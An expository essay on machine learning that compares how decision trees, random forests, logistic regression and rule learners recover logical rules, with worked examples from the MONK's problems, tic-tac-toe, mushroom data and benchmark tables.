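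A vote of trees can express patterns that its individual trees cannot. In the example with five warning signs, each tree could test only three signs and predict whatever the majority of those three indicates. There are ten such trees, one for each way to pick three signs. For a patient with exactly three signs, seven of the ten trees predict "yes". For a patient with exactly two, only three trees do. The majority vote is therefore right for every patient, even though each tree alone is right for only 81% of the 32 possible combinations of signs.

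Averaging also smooths staircases. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech illustrate this with classifiers that divide the cases into a grid and give each cell its majority label. One grid performs badly, but the majority vote of many grids, each shifted by a random amount, is more accurate and more stable. Suppose the grids in the income example have intervals of width 0.1, with separate random shifts for the income and spending cuts. About 60% of them then put an applicant whose income is 0.01 above spending in a cell where the majority label is "yes". A single grid is wrong about this applicant about 40% of the time, but the vote of several hundred grids is almost certain to be right. Away from the edges, the vote's boundary approaches the true diagonal as the number of grids grows.

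A real forest does this less well. Its trees learn from overlapping samples of the same rows, so their cuts tend to be similar, and there may be few rows near the boundary. The forest also needs hundreds of trees to approximate a comparison that a person could write in four words.

### Why greedy trees miss the exclusive-or

A tree can represent the hallway light with three splits, but the usual training procedure may not find them. Like the older rule learners, it is greedy and always picks the split that immediately separates the labels best. If all four combinations of switch positions are equally common, neither switch alone helps predict the light, so a first split on either doesn't separate the labels at all. But after a split on one switch, splitting on the other separates them perfectly.

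This does no harm with only two yes/no columns, because any first split is a good one, but it can do harm with numeric columns. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) analyses a square in which the label depends on whether exactly one of two numbers is above ½. The greedy procedure places its first cut at random and the next ones correctly, at ½ on the other number. If the first cut lands at 0.2, the 30% of cases between 0.2 and 0.5 on that number get the wrong label. Another level of splits would fix this.

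The main difficulty is irrelevant columns. If a table has 98 of them besides the two switches, some will look slightly better than the switches by chance, so the first split is more or less random. A table of 1,000 rows allows about ten levels of splits before the groups shrink to single rows. A path through ten randomly chosen columns includes at least one switch only 19% of the time, and often too late to be useful.

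In *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024), Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian prove that, when yes/no columns are independent and evenly split, a greedy tree needs a number of rows that grows exponentially with the number of columns to learn an exclusive-or, even if the labels contain no noise. Random forests have the same limitation. A search for the tree with the lowest error overall needs a number of rows that grows only with the logarithm of the number of columns, so the limitation comes from the greedy search rather than a lack of information in the data.

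Greedy trees can still do well on interactions between columns if the pattern builds up in steps, so that each new effect involves at most one attribute that has not appeared in an earlier one. For example, if *x*₁ and *x*₂ each have some effect of their own, a greedy tree can find them and then discover that *x*₃ matters in combination with them. In practice the effects may be faint, and then the tree needs more rows. In one example from Tan and colleagues, making one attribute's own effect ten times weaker multiplies the minimum number of rows by 100, up to the exponential limit. They acknowledge that their assumption of evenly split, independent columns is unlikely to hold in any real dataset. Real columns usually have at least a faint relationship with the label.

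A less greedy procedure can avoid the problem. In *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees*, Zou, Mao and colleagues (2026) judge a first split by the errors that remain after good splits below it. For trees with two levels, their method guarantees the fewest possible training errors, so it would find the two switches among any number of other columns, provided that no other tree fits the training rows equally well. For deeper trees, it uses greedy splits to estimate the errors further down. This lets it handle tables of up to 60 million rows, but it no longer guarantees the best tree.

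### Published rules as points scores

Do the rules that programs learn from real tables look more like the hallway light or like the warning signs? One rule that Jaakkola and colleagues obtained for heart disease is

*(p₁ and p₂) or (p₁ and not p₃) or (p₂ and not p₃),*

where the conditions relate to a colour test of the blood vessels, a thallium test and chest pain. It means "at least two of these three: *p*₁, *p*₂, not *p*₃". The six literals are a points score with one point each and a cutoff of two, which is probably how a doctor would prefer to remember it.

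The short breast cancer rule, "benign if *p*₁ is false, or if *p*₂ and *p*₃ are both false", can also be written as a points score. It has the same form as the loan rule, so the same points work, with "*p*₁ is false" in place of the guarantor. The hepatitis rule is an "or" of three conditions, so each condition can score one point, and one point is enough to satisfy the rule.

Jaakkola and colleagues list one example rule for each of their 12 datasets, and at least seven of these are points scores. Three of the seven consist of a single condition. The most complicated of the seven predicts which students drop out, using three terms and five attributes. It is equivalent to a score that gives five points for unpaid tuition fees, three each for low first-semester grades and few units passed in the second semester, and one each for few units passed in the first semester and low second-semester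 grades, with a cutoff of eight. Here the logical rule is probably easier to read than the points score.

Looking for a points score can also reveal mistakes. The breast cancer rule in this list has six terms and 15 literals, and it uses four measurements of the cells. It is almost the same as "benign if at least two of the four measurements are low", where "low" means no higher than the median. The only exception is a tumour with a high chromatin measurement and three low ones, which the rule classifies as not benign. If one of the other three measurements were high as well, the rule would classify the tumour as benign. That makes no medical sense, and no points score could behave this way. This probably happened because the training rows contained few or no such tumours, and the program answers "no" for any combination it has not seen. Someone reading the 15 literals could easily miss this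 mistake.

The German credit rule in the list is not a points score either, because for some applicants the status of their current account determines which of two categories of credit history counts in their favour. This could be a real interaction, or the program may have fitted noise in a table of 1,000 rows.

*TT-SPARSE* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) provides a more direct test. Its model is made of small rule units, each of which takes a few yes/no conditions and returns yes or no. A final weighted sum combines the units' outputs with the original columns. Each unit is a linear threshold function, which the program converts into an equivalent DNF rule by listing all combinations of its inputs.

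To test whether this restriction reduces accuracy, Soegeng and colleagues built a second version whose units contain a small neural network and can express any function of their inputs. They first trained single units on all 256 functions of three attributes. The flexible units learned all of them, and the threshold units learned only the 104 (40.6%) that are linear threshold functions. They then compared the two versions on 27 real datasets, tuning both and repeating each run with five random seeds. The threshold version did better on 24 of them. On the 14 datasets with two classes, the flexible version's ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.013 lower on average. Its rules were also 43 literals longer.

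The rules from the threshold units were also short. A threshold function of five attributes can need up to ten terms as a DNF rule, as "at least three of five" does. The learned units with five inputs needed 3.6 terms on average, and 2.2 when the program could assign either answer to combinations that never occurred in the training rows. Counting patterns that need long DNF rules were apparently rare.

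Soegeng and colleagues conclude that threshold units suit the structure of real tables and that the restriction protects them from overfitting. But the differences in accuracy are small, and all three researchers are affiliated with a company that sells products based on the threshold version. The flexible units may also have lost partly because they have many more weights to train. The threshold model as a whole can still express exclusive-or patterns, so the result doesn't show that real tables lack them. One unit can detect "first up and second not up", another can detect "second up and first not up", and the final sum can combine the two.

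## When the right answer is a rule, which models find it?

On most real tables nobody knows the true pattern, so a low score could mean that a program missed a rule or that there was no rule to find. Researchers can remove this doubt by generating the labels from a known rule. The best-known tests of this kind date from a summer school on machine learning, held at a Belgian priory in July 1991. *The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991) describes three tasks, named after the priory's monks, and reports the results of 19 learning methods. Each method's advocates, often its creators, ran it.

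The tasks concern imaginary robots with six attributes: head shape and body shape (round, square or octagonal), smiling (yes or no), the object held (sword, balloon or flag), jacket colour (red, yellow, green or blue) and tie (yes or no). These allow 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 432 different robots. The rules for a "yes" are:

- Problem 1: the head and body have the same shape, or the jacket is red. There are 124 training rows.
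- Problem 2: exactly two of the six attributes have their first value (round, round, smiling, sword, red, tie). There are 169 training rows.
- Problem 3: the jacket is green and the robot holds a sword, or the jacket is not blue and the body is not octagonal. There are 122 training rows, and about 5% of them have the wrong label.

The test set is all 432 robots, including the ones used for training. The table gives the percentage that each method classified correctly. The logistic regression figures come from *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022), and the rest come from Thrun and colleagues.

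| Method | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 50.0 | 67.1 | 52.8 |
| Logistic regression | 71.1 | 61.4 | 97.0 |
| ID3 (greedy decision tree) | 98.6 | 67.9 | 94.4 |
| CN2 (rule list) | 100 | 69.0 | 89.1 |
| mFOIL (rule learner that can compare attributes) | 100 | 69.2 | 100 |
| AQ17-DCI (rule learner that invents attributes) | 100 | 100 | 94.2 |
| Backpropagation (neural network) | 100 | 100 | 93.1 |

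### Matching shapes

In problem 1, the condition "red jacket" alone correctly classifies about 75% of the robots. These are all the robots with a red jacket and the two thirds of the others whose head and body shapes differ.

A weighted sum can give points for a round head and for a round body, but it has no way to give points for a match. To see how much this costs, take nine robots without red jackets that differ only in their shapes, one for each pair of head and body. Three of them match and should get a "yes". Suppose a score gives "yes" to both round-round and square-square. The mixed robots, round-square and square-round, have the same total points between them, so at least one of them also reaches the cutoff. The possibilities are therefore:

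- no matching robot gets a "yes": three errors
- one does: at least two errors, the matching robots it misses
- two do: at least two errors, one missed robot and one false "yes"
- all three do: at least three errors, a false "yes" for each pair of shapes.

Every weighted sum is thus wrong about at least two of the nine combinations of head and body shape. Robots without red jackets make up three quarters of the total, so the error is at least 2/9 × 3/4 = 1/6, and no weighted sum can exceed 83.3% accuracy. A score that gives two points for a red jacket and one each for a round head and a round body, with a cutoff of two, reaches this limit. Logistic regression was less accurate than even the rule "red jacket" alone. Neither head shape nor body shape is informative on its own, so the model had little to learn from besides jacket color.

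The problem is easy for a rule learner. "Round head and round body" covers about 14 of the 124 training rows, and all of them are "yes". The same is true of the other two shapes, so four terms with seven literals are enough. mFOIL, which can compare attributes directly, returned the original rule that the head and body have the same shape or the jacket is red.

Greedy trees had mixed results. After a split on jacket colour, no single column helps to separate the remaining labels, as with the hallway light. ID3 still nearly solved the problem, but TDIDT, another greedy tree program, scored 75.7%.

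### Exactly two of six

Most of the programs that learn trees or rules failed on Problem 2. As with the odd number of switches, every term of a DNF rule must mention every attribute, because one more or one fewer first value turns a "yes" into a "no". The rule has 15 terms, one for each way to choose two of the six attributes, and 90 literals in all.

Only 64 training rows are "yes", or about four per term. Sašo Džeroski, who wrote mFOIL, blamed its poor result on this shortage and on the program's bias toward shorter rules. mFOIL still produced a long list of rules, but its accuracy was only two percentage points above the majority baseline.

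The tree program Assistant Professional grew a tree with 57 leaves and classified 351 of the 432 robots correctly, three fewer than a lookup table would have. A program that memorised the 169 training rows and answered "no" for every other robot would be wrong only about the 78 "yes" robots among the other 263, so it would get 354 right, or 81.9%. Assistant Professional's creators then worked out the rule themselves by studying the test robots.

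AQ17-DCI solved the problem by adding a column. It builds new attributes from the existing ones, for example by adding, multiplying or comparing them, and keeps those that separate the labels well. One of the functions its creators included by default counts how many attributes have a particular value. With that count as a column, the rule is a single literal, "the count of first values is two". Without that function, the program would probably have done poorly, like the others.

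A related program, AQ17-FCLS, allowed rules that need only some of their conditions to be true, so each rule works like a small points score. Two such rules covered all the "no" robots: "at least three first values" and "at least five attributes without their first value". But the program could not define "yes" as the negation of these rules, so it added 18 more rules for "yes" and scored 92.6%. The neural network probably succeeded for a similar reason, since its first layer computes several weighted sums with soft cutoffs and its output combines them.

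A single weighted sum cannot represent the rule exactly, but it can beat the baseline of always answering "no". A score that answers "yes" when at most two attributes have their first value classifies about 73.1% of the robots correctly. Logistic regression did worse than the baseline. It minimises log-loss rather than errors, and with 17 yes/no columns and 169 rows it probably also fitted some chance patterns.

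### A rule with some wrong labels

In problem 3, the second half of the rule, "jacket not blue and body not octagonal", classifies 97.2% of the robots correctly. The first half changes the answer only for the 12 robots with a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body. A random sample of 122 rows would contain three or four of them. The sample also has six wrong labels, so a program has very little evidence that the first half is more than noise.

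A neural network with a penalty on large weights, a cascade-correlation network and AQ17-FCLS all scored 97.2%. The "yes" rule from AQ17-FCLS was exactly the second half of the true rule. CN2, ID3, AQ17-DCI and the plain neural network did worse than this half rule, probably because they fitted some of the wrong labels.

A few programs scored 100%. mFOIL found the true rule plus a redundant literal. AQ14-NT learns rules, discards those that cover few rows, removes the training rows that only those rules explained, and learns again from the rest. Its creators called themselves "somewhat surprised" by the perfect score, given the noise. Luck may have helped, since so few rows showed the first half of the rule.

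This rule is also a linear threshold function. A robot gets one point for a green jacket and one for a sword, and loses two for a blue jacket and two for an octagonal body. The answer is "yes" if the total is at least zero. Logistic regression could therefore have represented the whole rule, but it scored 97.0%, apparently because it found only the larger part.

### The same problems with more rows

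More recent results on the MONK's problems look better, partly because the test is easier. Some files combine the training and test rows. For example, *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) lists 601 rows for problem 2, the sum of 169 training rows and 432 test rows, so 169 robots appear twice. *Pretrain on Small Synthetic Data, Scale Large for Free* (Phua, 2026) reports majority baselines that match these combined files. With five-fold cross-validation, each model trains on about 480 rows covering roughly 370 of the 432 robots, and nearly half of the held-out rows have an exact copy in the training data.

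Under these conditions, a decision tree scored 98.4%, 98.5% and 96.8% on the three problems. It probably did well on problem 2, where ID3 barely beat the baseline, more because of the extra rows than because of any improvement in trees. Logistic regression scored 74.6%, 61.9% and 96.4%, close to its results on the smaller training sets. This was expected for the first two problems, where no weighted sum can express the rule.

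*Surprisal Driven k-NN for Robust and Interpretable Nonparametric Learning* (2023) reports random forest scores of 100%, 83.3% and 98.0%, apparently also on the combined files. The forest scored well below Phua's single tree on problem 2, possibly because a forest considers only a few random attributes at each split and this rule needs all six. The two experiments may also have prepared the columns differently.

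### Tic-tac-toe

The tic-tac-toe data contain all 958 boards on which a game can end, if x moves first. The label is "yes" for the 626 boards on which x has won. Each of the nine squares holds an x, an o or nothing, which gives 27 yes/no columns. The true rule has eight terms, one for each line of three squares, and 24 literals. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015) gives these accuracies in five-fold cross-validation:

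| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bayesian Rule Lists | 100% |
| Random forest | 99% |
| Logistic regression | 98% |
| C5.0 (decision tree) | 94% |
| CART (decision tree) | 90% |

Bayesian Rule Lists searches for a rule list that is probable given the data and some prior expectations about the list's size. It found the eight winning lines in every fold, but the researchers had set those expectations to about eight rules with about three conditions each, which matches the correct rules.

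Logistic regression probably gets 98% on a pattern made of eight "and" terms by counting marks. Because x moves first, it has one more mark than o when it wins, and the two have equal numbers when o wins. A model that adds a point for every x, subtracts one for every o and predicts a win for x at one point or more is therefore right about every board that somebody has won. It is wrong only about the 16 draws, where x also has one more mark. That makes it right on 942 of 958 boards, which matches the 98.3% Phua reports for logistic regression. On an unfinished board where x has just moved, such a model would wrongly predict a win, while the eight-term rule would still be right.

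Models that learn logical rules can fail too. In *A Nested Genetic Algorithm for Explaining Classification Data Sets with Decision Rules* (2022), the algorithm produced 31 rules for this table and still made 70 errors. In *Interpretable rule-based learning in an autonomous thermodynamic network* (2026), a Tsetlin machine, which learns many "and" terms and combines their votes, scored 67.8% on test boards, barely above the majority baseline of 65.3%. Its accuracy on the training boards was about the same, so the problem was not overfitting.

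Irrelevant columns make the task harder for forests. *Random Intersection Trees* (2013) reports that random forests did well on the original columns, but that their error rose sharply when the researchers added hundreds of noise columns.

### Mushrooms from a field guide

The labels in the MONK's and tic-tac-toe data were generated from a rule. Those in the mushroom data were not, yet a rule classifies them without error. The table has 8,124 rows and 22 attributes, such as odour and cap colour, and the label records whether the mushroom is poisonous. *Logical rules extracted from data* (Duch, 2010) lists four terms that Duch's group derived from a neural network. Each line below adds one term to the rule.

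| Poisonous if | Poisonous rows missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| it has an odour other than almond or anise | 120 | 98.52% |
| or its spore print is green | 48 | 99.41% |
| or it has no odour, the stalk is scaly below the ring and not brown above it | 8 | 99.90% |
| or it grows among leaves and has a white cap | 0 | 100% |

The full rule has nine literals and uses six of the 22 attributes. The shorter versions err only by misclassifying poisonous mushrooms as edible, which is the worse kind of mistake. Other programs had produced much more complicated rules. Duch lists one program that needed 300 rules with more than 8,000 conditions and was right only 91% of the time.

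Duch's group measured accuracy on the same rows in which it found the rules, but Dash and colleagues also reported 100% for their mushroom rules on held-out rows in cross-validation. Almost every other model performs equally well. The forest in *Surprisal Driven k-NN* scored 100%, as did Phua's logistic regression and decision tree. *Mondrian Forests* (2014), which studies a variant of random forests, left out the mushroom data because even very simple logical rules exceed 99% accuracy on it.

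The origin of the rows helps explain this. According to its documentation, *Mushroom Database* (1987), the table's 8,124 rows describe "hypothetical samples" of 23 species from a field guide. Each species has about 350 rows on average, presumably made by combining the features that the guide lists for it, and every row of a species has the same label. A rule therefore only has to separate the 23 species into two groups, using 22 attributes.

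This also weakens the evidence from cross-validation. When a tenth of the rows are held out at random, hundreds of rows from the same species remain in the training data. The test shows that the rule works for new combinations of features within these 23 species, but not that it works for other species. According to the guide, no simple rule determines whether a mushroom is edible. The table also counts species of unknown edibility as poisonous.

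Researchers still use these datasets despite their limitations. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) includes the mushroom data and the MONK's problems among its six benchmarks for extracting rules from neural networks.

### How often does a program return the true rule?

A program can be highly accurate without finding the rule, as logistic regression was on tic-tac-toe. A stricter test checks whether the returned rule is logically equivalent to the true one, meaning that both give the same answer for every possible case. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (Phua, 2026) applies this test to a pretrained rule learner, a neural network trained on random DNF rules and small tables labelled by those rules. Given a new table, the network calculates statistics for each literal, such as how often the literal is true among the "yes" rows and among the "no" rows, and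 outputs a DNF rule without further training.

For each rule size, Phua generated 2,000 random rules over 12 yes/no attributes. The network returned an equivalent rule this often:

| Size of the true rule | True rule returned |
|---|---|
| 1 term, 1 literal | 99.5% |
| 1 term, 2 literals | 91.5% |
| 1 term, 3 literals | 81.7% |
| 4 terms, 1 literal each | 34.2% |
| 4 terms, 3 literals each | 24.0% |

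The network's predictions were still right 85% to 100% of the time, so a wrong rule often did nearly as well as the true one. Phua attributes the sharp drop with more terms to the network having to find several separate patterns, while a longer term only requires it to learn one pattern more precisely.

The small size of the tables may explain part of the difficulty. The network trained on tables of 24 to 48 rows, and if the test tables were equally small, some did not contain enough information to identify the rule. There are about 400 billion different rules with four terms of three literals over 12 attributes, but a column of 24 yes/no labels can take only about 17 million different forms, so no method can identify the rule from a table that short. Rules with four single-literal terms pose a different problem because they give "yes" for 15 of every 16 random rows, which leaves about three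 "no" rows in a table of 48.

Phua also added up to 32 distractors, columns that are not in the true rule but are correlated with the label. Accuracy stayed above 92%, and Phua concludes that the network learns to ignore them. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, because in the most extreme setting each distractor agreed with the label 90% of the time, so a network that relied on several of them could also predict very well. Counting how often the network recovered the true rule would have shown whether it ignored the distractors.

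A further experiment flipped some of the labels at random. With no flips, RIPPER scored 98.4%, a decision tree 100% and the pretrained network 92.3%. With 30% of the labels flipped, RIPPER and the tree fell to about 70%, while the network still scored 87.4%. The tree probably memorised every flipped label, which would make it agree with the true labels on 70% of the rows.

The network did poorly on real tables. Trained on a fifth of the tic-tac-toe boards, it scored 56.6%, below the majority baseline. One rule it gave for this table has a single term, about the centre and middle-left squares, instead of one for each of the eight winning lines. But few methods did well with so few boards, with RIPPER scoring 56.0% and XGBoost 69.4%.

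The later paper, *Pretrain on Small Synthetic Data*, examines the effect of adding attributes. The original network was trained on random rules with at most 12 attributes. Its predictions matched the labels it had been given 87% of the time with six attributes and 49% with 1,024, which is no better than chance. Phua then changed the network so that renaming or negating columns, or swapping the two labels, changes the output rule only in the corresponding way. The revised network's match rate fell from 93% to 89% over the same range.

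These percentages measure the fit to labels that the network could see. Its rules were less accurate on new rows, and Phua says the main obstacle is rules with several terms, rather than the number of attributes. On a score from 0 to 1 for recovering the terms of the true rule, the revised network got 0.36, CART 0.42 and RIPPER 0.87. RIPPER, Cohen's 1995 program, was trained afresh on each table. It recovered far more of the right terms, but its rules were nearly three times as long.

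The revised network also repeated the 1991 pattern on the MONK's problems. On problem 1 it scored 74.6%, about the same as the rule "red jacket" alone. On problem 2 it scored 55.9%, below the majority baseline. On problem 3, all eight versions Phua trained returned the term "body not octagonal and jacket not blue", with an average accuracy of 96.4%. Phua's example rule for this problem leaves out the green jacket and the sword.

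## How close do short rules come on individual datasets?

The labels in the tic-tac-toe dataset follow an exact rule. Most tables of patients, borrowers or voters have no such rule, so any short rule makes mistakes on them. Random forests make mistakes on these tables too, and their lead over short rules ranges from nothing to more than 20 percentage points.

### One attribute against a whole tree

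*Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993), an early and influential test of short rules, describes a program called 1R, whose rules look at a single attribute. 1R first cuts numeric attributes into intervals. On most tables, every interval except the last must contain more than six rows with the same label, because otherwise the program could give nearly every row its own interval and memorise the labels. For each attribute, 1R then gives every value the most common label among the training rows with that value. It keeps the attribute that makes the fewest errors on the training rows.

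Holte compared 1R with C4, a leading decision-tree program of the time, on 16 datasets. He trained both programs on a random two thirds of each dataset's rows and scored them on the rest, then averaged the scores over 25 such splits.

| Dataset | Majority baseline | 1R | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer recurrence | 70.3 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Chess endgames | 52.2 | 67.6 | 99.2 |
| Glass, six types | 35.5 | 53.8 | 63.2 |
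| Glass, two types | 53.4 | 72.9 | 74.3 |
| Heart disease | 54.5 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| Hepatitis | 79.4 | 76.3 | 81.2 |
| Horse colic | 63.0 | 81.0 | 83.6 |
| Hypothyroidism | 95.2 | 97.2 | 99.1 |
| Iris flowers | 33.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Labour contracts | 64.9 | 71.5 | 77.2 |
| Lymphography | 56.7 | 70.7 | 77.5 |
| Mushrooms | 51.8 | 98.4 | 100 |
| Sick euthyroid | 90.7 | 95.0 | 97.7 |
| Soybean diseases | 36.2 | 81.0 | 97.5 |
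| Votes in Congress | 61.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| Votes, best column removed | 61.4 | 86.8 | 89.4 |

Averaged over the 16 tables, accuracy is 60.0% for the majority baseline, 80.2% for 1R and 85.9% for C4. Using only one attribute, 1R achieves nearly four fifths of C4's improvement over the baseline. Much of the 5.7-point gap between 1R and C4 comes from chess endgames and soybean diseases, and the average gap on the other 14 tables is 3.1 points. On breast cancer recurrence and hepatitis, 1R does worse than the baseline, and C4 beats the baseline by less than two points.

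The soybean and chess tables were the hardest for 1R, although researchers may have prepared both to be easy. 1R's rules use one attribute, so they cannot predict more classes than that attribute has values. The soybean table has four diseases, but only five of its 35 attributes have four or more values. In the chess table, 35 of the 36 attributes have two values, and the label depends on combinations of them. A chess expert designed these attributes so that ID3, an ancestor of C4, could solve the problem with a tree. Holte suspects that somebody also chose the soybean attributes to make simple rules work.

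C4's trees were larger than 1R's rules, but the difference is smaller for a single prediction. The deepest path in a tree had 6.6 tests on average, while the average case went through only 2.3. Larger trees were also not always more accurate. On the votes table, a 12-leaf tree that Holte cites from another team was 88.2% accurate, while 1R's three-leaf rule was 95.2% accurate.

Holte doubted that these datasets cover every kind of problem people meet in practice, and looked into how researchers had made each one. Nine were natural or very probably so, two seemed engineered, and nobody had published how the other five were made. Holte concluded that the results hold for a class of problems that often arises, but not for "hard" problems, such as predicting a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence or the outcome of a chess game from the positions of the pieces.

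Holte's survey of published results on the same tables includes a few methods that, like logistic regression, classify by a weighted sum, and their results are mixed. A perceptron, an early kind of neural network, scored 93.9% on the chess table, 26 points above 1R, but 60.5% on heart disease, 13 points below 1R. Linear discriminant analysis scored 98.0% on the iris flowers but 93.9% on hypothyroidism, below the baseline. The experiments differed in many ways, so only the large differences are informative.

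### Twelve tables against tuned forests

A single tree is a fairly weak baseline by current standards. Jaakkola and colleagues compared the rules from their counting method with random forests and XGBoost on 12 datasets. Seven came from the public archive of the University of California, Irvine (UCI), one records gene activity in colon tissue samples, and four came from *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022).

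The comparison was demanding for the rules. For every training split, the researchers tried 100 settings for the forest, which could have up to 3,000 trees, and 100 for XGBoost. Both models also used the original numbers, while the rules used only whether each number was above the median.

The study does not give majority baselines, so the next table adds them. The baselines for heart disease, hepatitis and votes come from Holte. Grinsztajn and colleagues kept equal numbers of each label in their datasets, so the baseline for those is 50%. The others come from each dataset's label counts. For university dropouts, the study reduced three labels to two, and the baseline assumes that those two are dropouts and everyone else.

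| Dataset | Rows | Majority baseline | Short rule | Random forest | XGBoost | Attributes in rule (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 4,521 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 1.3 |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 65.0 | 95.9 | 97.4 | 97.1 | 3.8 |
| Votes in Congress | 435 | 61.4 | 96.3 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 1.0 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 74.3 | 74.7 | 3.9 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 54.5 | 81.2 | 81.8 | 80.8 | 3.9 |
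| Hepatitis | 155 | 79.4 | 80.7 | 78.2 | 79.0 | 2.7 |
| University dropouts | 4,424 | 67.9 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 5.8 |
| Colon tissue | 62 | 64.5 | 80.6 | 83.9 | 72.6 | 2.1 |
| Forest cover | 423,680 | 50.0 | 74.7 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 2.5 |
| Electricity prices | 38,474 | 50.0 | 72.1 | 88.1 | 93.3 | 7.5 |
| Eye movements | 7,608 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 65.0 | 67.2 | 5.5 |
| Road safety | 111,762 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 80.0 | 83.2 | 5.4 |

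The rules' clearest result is on the votes table, where one condition, whether a member of Congress voted to freeze physicians' fees, identifies the member's party about as well as hundreds of trees do. Holte removed this column to make the harder version of the table. On heart disease, a rule with about four attributes comes within 0.6 points of the forest, or about two patients out of 303. It also does much better than C4 did in Holte's experiment (73.6%), although C4 trained on fewer rows.

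The breast cancer rules look almost as close, at 95.9% accuracy against 97.4% for the forest. They misclassify about 28 of the 683 tumours, and the forest about 18. Whether ten extra mistakes are acceptable depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake are.

On bank marketing, where about 88.5% of the customers turned the offer down, all three models are about as accurate as always predicting a refusal. Out of 4,521 customers, the rule classifies about 15 more correctly than this baseline, and the forest about 28 more. Their near-tie is weak evidence about how well rules perform, because neither model improves much on the baseline.

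The other gaps also look different when the baseline is taken into account. The rule trails the forest by 3.5 points on German credit and by 6.9 points on road safety. But on German credit the rule beats the baseline by only 0.8 points, less than a fifth of the forest's gain, while on road safety it achieves more than three quarters of the forest's gain. Jaakkola and colleagues use road safety as an example, comparing a three-term rule that scored 73.2% on one test split with 83.2% for "black box classifiers". The 83.2% is XGBoost's score, and the forest scored 80.0%.

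The study does not test logistic regression. Most of its example rules, including those for votes, heart disease and hepatitis, are points scores, which a weighted sum could match exactly. Logistic regression might not find those weights, but it could also use the original numbers instead of splitting them at the median. It would probably do about as well as the rules on these datasets.

### Why the benchmark tables are harder

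The widest gaps between rule and forest are on forest cover (22.9 points) and electricity prices (16.0). Both tables come from the collection of Grinsztajn and colleagues, who deliberately left out easy datasets. They ran a logistic regression, a neural network and gradient-boosted trees with default settings, and dropped a dataset if the logistic regression scored within 5% of both of the others. The 5% is relative, so if the better of the other two scored 90%, the dataset stayed only if logistic regression scored about 85.5% or less. They reason that when a simple and a complex model score nearly the same, both are probably close to the best possible score.

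A weighted sum therefore falls clearly short on every dataset that passed the filter. Any rule that is a points score would fall short too, at least if it used the same columns. The filter only limits how well logistic regression can do, so we can't tell from it whether the rule or the regression would do better on these four tables. Grinsztajn and colleagues also removed datasets whose label is an exact function of the columns, such as those about poker and chess, which excludes the other kind of table on which short rules do very well.

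The datasets also differ in size. The collection excludes tables with fewer than 3,000 rows, and six of the other eight datasets in the study by Jaakkola and colleagues are smaller than that. A forest can learn much more detail from 423,680 rows than from 303, so the filter may explain only part of the contrast.

The program could use up to ten attributes in its rules for forest cover but chose 2.5 on average, because larger sets did not improve validation accuracy by more than one percentage point. More conditions of the same kind would not have closed the gap. One rule is, in effect, "elevation above the median or soil type 22, and not soil type 12". It splits elevation only at the median, while a random forest can split it at dozens of heights. The program also chose attributes one at a time, so its later choices may have been soil types that mostly repeat the information in elevation.

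Median cuts also handicap rules on electricity prices. They reduce the time of day to a single condition, before or after the middle of the day. A rule with only this condition cannot pick out a morning or evening peak, but a tree can with two or three cuts.

Some of the random forest's lead on these two tables may not carry over to new cases. The electricity table records the Australian market every half hour and includes the date. When researchers choose test rows at random, the half-hours just before and after a test row are usually in the training data, and a random forest can use the date to find them. That would not help predict next week's prices. The forest cover table has a similar weakness. Its rows are neighbouring patches of land, and some columns give distances to roads and water, which together nearly identify a patch's location. Testing on a later month or on land in a different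 forest would show how much of the lead remains.

### Cutting in better places

*Globally Interpretable Classifiers via Boolean Formulas with Dynamic Propositions* lets the search for short formulas choose its own cutoffs, to test whether better cutoffs help. It covers seven UCI tables, six from the earlier list and one about diabetes. The rules were less than one point behind the reference models on bank marketing and four points behind on German credit, the widest gap of the seven.

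The clearest gain was on university dropouts, where the counting method had been 5.6 points behind the forest. The gap is now apparently at most four points, since the paper gives four as the largest for any table. Free cutoffs also often made the rules shorter.

The rules' four-point deficit on German credit is almost as large as the forest's 4.3-point lead over the baseline in the earlier study, so the rules had probably learned very little. One rule only checks whether a number, presumably the size of the loan, is below 10,876, and it gives nearly every applicant the same answer.

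On bank marketing, the search repeatedly returned the rule "yes if the customer has accepted before, or if the call lasted at least 767 seconds", with slightly different cutoffs for call length. Its accuracy on four test splits ranged from 88.1% to 90.3%, so its lowest score was slightly below the baseline of 88.5%. The rule is also impractical, because the length of a call is known only after it ends, when the bank already has the customer's answer.

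The breast cancer example is better. The rule predicts a benign tumour unless the bare nuclei score at least 6, the clump thickness at least 7 or the uniformity of cell size at least 5. It classified 97.1% of its test rows correctly, while the median-cut rule with three conditions classified 94.1% of its own correctly. Each test split had only 68 or 69 tumours, so the difference is two tumours.

The formula search is too slow for the large benchmark tables, so the paper doesn't show whether better cutoffs would close the gaps on forest cover and electricity. They might narrow the gaps, but a formula with many cutoffs per column would no longer be short.

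### How much a small table can settle

The hepatitis results show that accuracy on a single test split can be unreliable. On five of the ten training splits, the counting method returned the same three-condition rule, based on albumin, bilirubin and a tissue test. The rule's accuracy on the five corresponding test splits ranged from 61.5% to 92.3%.

These percentages correspond to 8 and 12 correct answers out of 13. Jaakkola and colleagues list 155 patients, which would give 15 or 16 per split, but they removed rows with missing values, which seems to have left about 130. If a rule is right 80% of the time, its score on 13 random patients has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so chance alone would commonly produce a range like this.

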